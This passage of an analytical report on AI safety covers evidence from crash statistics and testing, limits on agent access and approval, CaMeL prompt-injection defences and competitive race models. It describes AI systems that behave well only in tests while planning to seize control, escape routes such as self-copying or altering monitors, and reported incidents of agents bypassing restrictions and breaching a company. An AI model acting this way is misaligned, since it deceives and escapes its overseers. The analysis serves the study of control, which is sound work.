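| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

When no crashes have been recorded, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the crash rate. In Los Angeles, the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles, which puts their rate below about 0.04 per million miles, far below the human rate. In Atlanta, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of serious-injury crashes there doesn't yet show that the cars have fewer of them than human drivers.

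An independent study gives a lower but still large estimate of the benefit. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

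San Francisco looks much better in Waymo's figures partly because they cover injury crashes and more recent driving, and partly because they use a different comparison group of human drivers. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across each urban area, but Waymo's cars drive more in dense districts and late at night, when crashes are more common. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) estimates that people who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. After adjusting for this, the paper finds 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million Waymo miles.

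### Widening the limits

Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded one city at a time, to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. It started small in each place. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 140,000 miles without a driver in 2023 and about 5 million in 2024. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo may also let its cars drive in more kinds of weather, since *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that the system it introduced in February 2026 has new radar software for rain and snow.

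Evidence about rare failures in new conditions always comes after a system's use has been extended to them. Waymo drove 140,000 miles in its first year in Los Angeles, a distance in which human drivers would have about 0.02 serious-injury crashes. That year could therefore provide almost no evidence about such crashes, and Waymo had to rely on its record elsewhere.

Insurers have to judge how far such a record carries over. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated crash risk from 116 million Waymo miles, more than 90% of them in three metropolitan areas. The model gave a city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and based the rest of the estimate on all the cities together. A new city has no record, so an insurer would have to rely on records from other cities, preferably the most similar ones. But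 Jang calculates that detecting whether a learned measure of similarity improves the predictions would take data from about 12 cities. Every software update also changes the risk, and some of the miles in a long record were driven by earlier versions of the software.

A rare event can also happen inside the approved domain. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The street was within Cruise's service area, but what happened there was very unusual. The crash contributed to the end of Cruise's driverless program.

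Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for researchers to calculate its crash rate, and most other operators don't either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares types of crash instead of rates. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo, the figure was 14, but there were so few crashes that it could be anywhere from zero to 45.

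Even obvious failures can be hard to classify from a company's own account. Jang used a language model to read the operators' crash descriptions. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model's output matched this in only seven.

### A less restricted approach

Owners can use Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on highways and city streets without being limited to a service area, so it covers many more situations than Waymo's robotaxi system. A person must watch the road and be ready to take over, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver. IIHS warns that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

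*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), an article critical of Tesla in the newsletter Motorhead, reports that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of the system's miles in about a year. From January to September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 crashes with airbag deployments off highways and 536 on them, both more than double the number a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than mileage, while Tesla says the system has one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Neither claim shows how the software would perform without a human supervising it.

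Tesla also runs robotaxis without a driver. In figures from July, the company claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the 3/n rule, a clean record over that distance is consistent with a rate of up to 7.9 incidents per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that human rate, a person would have about a 21% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash.

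Waymo's restricted approach has produced much better evidence of safety. The restrictions made this evidence easier to collect, because Waymo's cars drove many millions of miles in a few cities where researchers could find comparable human drivers. This does not prove that the restrictions caused Waymo's low crash rate, since the two companies also use different sensors and software. The restrictions also limited Waymo's coverage, and after about six years of public service, its published comparison covers five metropolitan areas.

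### When a system recognizes a test

Test results are weaker evidence about an AI system that might seek power than about a robotaxi. A robotaxi brakes the same way whether or not an inspector will see the results, so a mile of test driving is good evidence about a similar mile with a passenger. An AI system with strategic awareness might behave well in tests so that its developers will release it.

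AI models increasingly recognize when people are testing them. This matters for the 3/n limit because a system's behavior depends partly on whether a situation seems real. A test can match real use in subject, length and language and still not seem real.

Suppose a system misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, and it recognizes 90% of its tests as tests. Nearly every situation in real use seems real to it, so situations that seem real are about ten times as common in use as in testing. That makes r about 10, and the upper limit on failures after 10,000 clean tests rises from 300 to 3,000 per million uses. If the system recognizes 99% of its tests, the limit is 30,000. If it recognizes all of them, no test has covered the situations in which it would misbehave, so testing sets no limit on failures.

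The developer may not know which case applies, because the system passes its tests in all of them. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the system recognizes every one as a test. A filter for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help either, since the dangerous inputs may be ordinary customer requests.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying requests that customers have sent. They can also check a random sample of real uses afterward. If reviewers examine 10,000 of these and find no misbehavior, the limit of 300 per million applies again, provided the reviewers would have recognized misbehavior and the pattern of use stays the same. Similarly, Waymo's crash statistics are convincing because they come from real journeys.

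Developers get evidence from real use only after the system has had the chance to do harm. Waymo could study its early crashes and improve the next version of its software. But if an AI system behaved well until it had a real chance to take control, reviewers could examine thousands of its earlier actions and find nothing wrong, and after its first failure, people might no longer be able to correct it.

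## Limiting access and permissions, and what it costs

Tests may not reveal how an AI system would behave if it had a real chance to gain power, but its operators can make such chances rare by limiting what the system can affect. If a contractor has no access to the company bank account, his employer doesn't need to predict what he would do with it. But the same limits also block useful work. An agent without access to the account can't pay suppliers, and an agent that needs a person's approval can only work as fast as that person approves its actions.

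### What each limit prevents

The table lists the main limits on a system's access, permissions and users.

| Limit | Route to power it closes | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Copying itself or stolen data to outside computers | Looking up current information, using online services |
| Files | Finding passwords, changing the software that monitors it | Projects that draw on many documents |
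| Accounts | Acting in someone's name, granting itself more permissions | Sending email, making bookings, releasing software |
| Money | Renting computers, paying people to help | Buying supplies, placing advertisements |
| Length of unsupervised work | Completing a plan of many steps before anyone looks | Long programming or research projects |
| Approval of actions | Taking a step that a person would recognize as harmful | Fast work, and work while nobody is available |
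| Who may use it | Influencing large numbers of people, finding users willing to help it | Everything that people without access would have done with it |

An agent can sometimes use one kind of access to gain another. Suppose an office assistant has no permission to spend money, but can read its employer's files and send email. One of the files may contain the password to a payment account. Even if operators remove that file, the assistant can email a colleague and ask for a payment that sounds routine. Operators who want to control spending therefore have to think about files and email too.

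Some of these limits barely make a system less useful. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet needs one file and no internet connection. A personal assistant is much harder to restrict, because people want it to connect their email, calendar and bank account, and those connections would also make it dangerous.

### Giving an agent only what its task needs

Security engineers have long followed a rule called least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes as giving an entity the minimum privilege it needs for its stated function. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a calculator app because its developer knows the app never needs the microphone. It is harder to apply to a language model because the model can do many kinds of work, and the right permissions depend on the request. The person making the request may also know nothing about security.

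*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which operators can apply the rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The operators could:

- show it the payment tool but not the email tool;
- let it use the payment tool only once it has read the bill;
- allow payments only to the electricity company, and only up to $300;
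- let it see the amount due but not the user's full bank history;
- prevent any other agent it asks to read the bill from making payments.

With all five limits in place, the agent could do very little harm. But a person or program has to work out those limits from a short request that leaves it unclear whether to pay last month's overdue balance as well. The paper warns that such requests can be ambiguous, and that manipulated ones can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

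Setting the limits also takes work in advance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system of access limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as email and calendars. Each group of tasks needed its own way of classifying actions, rules about which actions the agent could combine, and keywords for interpreting requests. A company might have to do similar work for each of its departments.

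*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge authorization systems by the attacks they prevent and also by the delays they cause, the burden they place on users and how often they block actions that a task needs (false denials). Even a low rate of false denials can be a nuisance in long tasks. If a system wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, a task that takes 40 actions has a 33% chance of being blocked at least once.

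Some evidence of this friction comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12% of the times the agent stopped on its own, it was to request missing credentials or access, and another 11% were to request approval. Some of these stops may have been useful, for example if the user had a good reason to withhold a password.

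### Task success with and without restrictions

Researchers have measured the tradeoffs of one strict design, CaMeL, which protects agents from prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. CaMeL separates the model that makes decisions from the material that might contain the attack, whereas most defenses train the agent to ignore such instructions or warn it about them.

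Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes. A planning model, which receives only the request, writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the files are not deleted, because the program has no step that deletes anything. An attacker could still change the address in the notes, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action. One rule might allow reports to go only to colleagues.

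*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that this design stops nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The loss is much greater when an agent operates an ordinary computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as web browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. The planner had to write its whole program without seeing the screen, so it had to anticipate pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

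The researchers first ran three agents without CaMeL. They then reran each agent on the tasks it had solved, this time with a separate frontier model writing the plans in advance.

| Model operating the screen | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Solved with CaMeL in one attempt | Solved with CaMeL at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UITars-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
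| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

With one attempt, the Claude agent failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks it could do without the restriction. With five attempts, it completed many of them, but a user would benefit only if they could tell which attempt had worked. A failed attempt on a real computer might also delete a file or leave a form half-finished.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the restriction. An unrestricted agent would also fail some of the tasks it had once solved if it tried them again, and the comparison leaves out any tasks that only the restricted agent could solve. On all 339 tasks that a program could score, UITars solved 60 in one attempt without CaMeL and 51 with it, or 15% fewer. With CaMeL and three attempts, it solved 77. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL improved small models' performance by up to 19%, but that figure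 relies on the three attempts, and the planner was a much stronger model than UITars.

For large models, however, the experiment may understate the loss, because the researchers limited agents to 15 steps to save time and money. Claude's overall score without CaMeL was therefore 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. Tasks that need more than 15 steps are probably also the hardest to plan without looking at the screen.

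The restrictions hurt performance much more in some programs than in others. Within five attempts, the restricted Claude agent solved 11 of its 12 tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only four of its 13 spreadsheet tasks. Performance also depended on which model did the planning. On 17 tasks chosen to compare nine planners, GPT-5 solved the most, with 12, and Grok-4 came second with 10. All of these models are at least a generation old, so a current planner might lose less performance.

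Security also takes computation. The restricted agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unrestricted one. A similar design, Fides, calls the planner again after every step without showing it what the tools returned. Fides did about as well on the tasks UITars had solved but used about 30 times as many tokens.

CaMeL does not stop every attack. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. CaMeL's design also assumes that the planner is trustworthy, so it would not stop a planning model whose own objectives led it to include harmful steps.

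When an agent writes a complete plan before acting, people can review it first, which could expose an attempt to seek power. But the average plan on OSWorld was 213 lines of code, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. At five seconds a line, a reviewer would need about 18 minutes to read it. Some OSWorld tasks are as simple as changing a font size, which the reviewer could do much faster by hand.

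### How much supervision people give agents

The people running an agent can choose how much to supervise it, whatever its abilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, an approver decides on the agent's requests, and an observer watches.

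By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Anthropic found that people who had used the program fewer than 50 times turned on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

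Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, although people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more corrections.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

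At that time, a one-hour limit on unsupervised work would therefore have affected fewer than one turn in a thousand. The burden would have fallen only on the most ambitious projects, and it grows with the size of the project. For example, 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Checking each agent for one minute every hour would have taken 880,000 minutes, or about seven years of full-time work for one person.

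Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

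People therefore seem to supervise agents least in work where mistakes are hardest to notice. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Whether people examine what they approve

Approval prevents harm only if the person reads and understands the request. Anthropic's data show how often users turned approval off, but not how carefully they read the requests.

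The interruptions are weak evidence that users are vigilant. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were mostly paying attention to whether the work was going well, so they might have no reason to interrupt an agent that did the job properly while also gaining access it did not need.

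Users are more likely to stop a harmful plan that takes several actions if they spread their attention across all sessions than if they read some sessions fully and ignore others. Suppose a plan needs five actions in one session, and a user who reads a harmful request recognizes it 80% of the time. If the user reads a random half of all requests, each harmful action has a 60% chance of getting through, and the plan succeeds about 8% of the time. If the user reads everything in half of the sessions and nothing in the other half, the plan succeeds about 50% of the time. Users who turn on automatic approval for whole sessions come close to the second pattern.

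Operators can save people's attention by requiring approval for fewer actions. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and a person spends 15 seconds on each request, approving all of them takes 50 minutes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the agent asked only about those, the person would see one or two requests per task and would have time to read them properly.

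This works well for ordinary mistakes, since people can usually undo reversible actions, but less well for power-seeking. An agent might gain a lot of access through steps that each look reversible, such as creating an account or changing a file's permissions. If it then used that access to copy itself elsewhere, undoing the earlier steps would not remove the copy.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather they focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its data suggest that many users would switch such approvals off if they could. Software work is also unusually easy to supervise, since people can run a program and see whether it works.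 In medicine or law, checking an agent's work might take as much expertise as doing it.

Monitoring can replace approval only if there is time to intervene. A person watching an agent edit a document can stop it after a bad paragraph, but if the agent is transferring money, they may notice the problem only after the money has gone.

### Keeping systems offline and limiting who uses them

Cutting off an AI system's internet access limits what it can do without requiring anyone to monitor it. In 2026, some AI agents bypassed restrictions that people had placed on them. Anthropic reported such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

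The suspension protects outside websites during tests, but it may make the tests less informative, because many customers use agents to search the web, fill in forms and compare prices. Developers can build imitation websites for an agent to practice on, but these will be much less varied than real ones, and a capable agent may notice that they are fake.

Companies can also limit who uses a system. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first. This mainly guards against people misusing a model, but it also limits the damage a model could do through its own flaws. Suppose a system misbehaves once in a million uses. If 50 partners each use it 2,000 times a day, it will misbehave about once every 10 days, and the developer may be able to investigate each case before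 the next. After a general release with 100 million uses a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day.

A limited release can therefore give developers time to find problems, but it delays access for everyone else, probably including small companies and independent researchers. The first partners may also use the system differently from the public, so its good behavior with them may not carry over to a wider release.

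### Whether people will keep the limits

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, call for a permanent limit on autonomy. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program displays what a model writes. At the next three, the model chooses between paths in the program, then which tools to use, and then whether to keep going. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without limits that people have set in advance. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

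One of their reasons is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. A person who checks the work every 10 steps could catch many mistakes before the agent builds on them.

Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusion on a review of research and product descriptions, which they compared with a list of values such as safety, accuracy and privacy. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also accept that a more autonomous agent can help in more ways and needs less guidance.

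Their proposal would not necessarily ban programming agents. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to one folder with no network connection could still be acceptable. Much depends on how tight the constraints are. An agent with access to every file and account in a company is also working within constraints, but those constraints would do little to prevent it from gaining power.

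Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic that ordinary measures will be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think it will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing part of many people's jobs. A summary of the essay lists control methods such as audits, monitoring, least privilege, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when something goes wrong.

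Slow adoption matters to their argument because it gives companies time to learn which limits work. In a set of slides, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that has to improve through use, and Waymo's city-by-city expansion fits this description.

Programming has changed much faster. According to a later Anthropic report based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The top of Narayanan's range would be 1.4 hours in a 40-hour week. The figures describe different groups, since Claude Code's users have chosen to work with an agent, but they show that some professions may have much less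 time to adapt than the economy as a whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to what they consider the median outcome. They reject the usual conception of superintelligence and do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that people can still understand and correct.

Critics of this optimism expect competition to weaken the limits. Gwern's point that slow human decisions hold back fast machines applies to approvals. Suppose an agent works on a task for 60 minutes and waits another 10 for a person's approval, so that waiting takes up 14% of the total time. If a new version does the same work in six minutes and the wait stays the same, waiting takes up 63%, and removing the approvals would make the agent more than twice as fast. Every improvement in speed gives the company a stronger reason to remove approvals.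 Human mistakes are another reason to remove people, as in advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers.

Anthropic's own staff show how supervision can decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stepping in less may have been right, because the agent needed less help. But people who mostly look for errors will check a better agent less often, even though being better at programming does not make an agent less likely to seek power.

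Many companies require a second signature on large payments, even though this slows work down, because one bad payment would cost more than all the delays. They are likely to keep requiring approval for similar decisions by AI agents, at least while the agents make mistakes that people can recognize.

In a fast-moving company, fixed limits on access will probably also last longer than approval requirements, because they take up nobody's time. A $300 spending limit causes no more delay when an agent works 10 times as fast. But the limit can prevent more useful work as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent could do more with $3,000, and its owner will be more tempted to let it spend that much.

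## Why restraint by some developers may not be enough

A developer that limits its own systems cannot control what other developers build. If 19 developers restrict their systems and a 20th does not, the 20th's system could still seek power, and everyone would bear the consequences.

The argument that restriction needs near-universal adoption has four premises:

1. For some valuable work, restricted systems are less useful than unrestricted ones.
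2. Some developers will therefore build unrestricted systems, even if others hold back.
3. One unrestricted system could do irreversible harm.
4. Restricted systems could not prevent that harm.

If all four premises are true, restriction protects people only if nearly every developer able to build a dangerous system adopts it. Restrictions clearly make agents and general-purpose models less useful for some work, though systems for fields such as weather forecasting lose little from them. It is harder to tell whether the other premises are true.

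### Weak systems and rising capabilities

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that an AI as limited as a sponge would be perfectly safe, but building one would not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Even if all the large developers agreed to hold back, he argues, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer chips and software stopped everywhere.

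On this view, the first developer must use its system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example is destroying all the world's graphics processors. A system capable of that would itself be dangerous, and Yudkowsky argues that no weaker system could stop every other project. People have not managed to do so themselves, so they would need a system that can do things they cannot.

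Carlsmith argues that a safety method effective only at low capability may become obsolete, because developers have strong incentives to make their most advanced systems more capable. The method's lasting value depends on whether success at one level of capability helps people find a method for the next. For example, developers might use restricted systems to do safety research, but those systems, and even slightly stronger ones, might not come up with an adequate plan. Developers who kept building stronger systems in search of a plan could eventually build a system they could not keep safe.

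### Why a developer might take the risk

Carlsmith compares the incentives to release risky AI systems to those behind climate change, where polluters bear only part of the harm their emissions cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing an AI system would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. If the company could lose at most its value of $50 billion, its expected loss is only $50 million, so it can still expect to gain from the release. After 100 independent releases like this, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%.

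The risk also grows with the number of developers, because they will differ in judgment and tolerance for danger. If 20 developers assess similar systems, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go ahead. Developers that spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster. Carlsmith notes that responsible developers often have more money and talent, which tends to counter this advantage.

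Suppose each of 20 developers restrains itself with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To raise this to 0.95, each developer would have to restrain itself with probability of about 0.997.

Real developers' choices are not independent. All of them could adopt the same cheap and effective safety method, or make the same mistake. If they always made the same choice, the chance of universal restraint would be 0.95. But restraint by others can also make it more profitable for a developer to abandon restraint, because the one unrestricted product would have no competition. In the extreme case, exactly one of the 20 always abandons restraint, and each is equally likely to do so. Each developer is still 95% reliable, but the chance of universal restraint is zero.

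Developers may also copy each other. Suppose their initial choices are independent, but once any developer abandons restraint, each remaining developer has a 50% chance of following. The chance of universal restraint is still 0.36, but the average number of unrestricted developers rises from one to about seven.

Even a developer that intends to be careful can fail. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

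### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

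A team receives 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that differences in skill matter more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and any win is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

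s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. At that point, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to several cases, all with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity e | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
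|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team with little chance of winning has less to lose by making a win riskier. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Information about capabilities increases it, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a long enough lead takes every precaution.

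Adding teams can slightly lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public information can also be safer than private information when µ and e are both low.

The model can be extended to partial adoption. With five teams, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, requiring every team to keep a safety level of at least 0.8 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% without changing any team's chance of winning. If one team ignores the minimum, its best choice is a safety level of s = 0.6, which gives it a 30% chance of winning. The total risk rises only to 26%, so restraint by the other four teams still provides most of the benefit.

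This result is encouraging only if the race ends when someone wins. In the model, a reckless team that comes second does no harm. Yudkowsky instead assumes that the second team will finish its dangerous system a few months later unless someone stops it. The model also leaves out repeated releases, which could let developers learn about each other's accidents, and customers who prefer safer products.

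### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models give some idea of how quickly other developers catch up. Releasing them also lets far more people decide whether to keep a restriction. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

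Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones on a general index of ability. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was released for download on November 4, 2026, it matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, so the companies' private models may have been further ahead.

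Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to the real gap.

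AISI found that two open-weight models from 2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

One developer's restriction can lose its effect when another developer releases a model with similar abilities. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which also had strong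 cyberattack abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison.

If only the leading closed developers hold back a dangerous ability, they might delay others from gaining it by three to ten months, based on these figures. The delay could be longer if other developers learn from the leaders' published methods and released models, because they would have less to copy. However, withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not produce a long delay.

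### What companies say they will do if rivals go ahead

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and what safeguards dangerous ones need. Some now make the company's restraint depend partly on what its competitors do.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped the pledge partly because an executive thought it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections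 would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

*AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a site critical of AI, says that a clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

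Such a clause can be reasonable for a single company. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, another may add little risk, and a company that keeps its strict rules loses business for a small benefit. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards. Companies might also disagree about whether a rival's safeguards were really weaker, and each would have a financial reason to conclude that they were.

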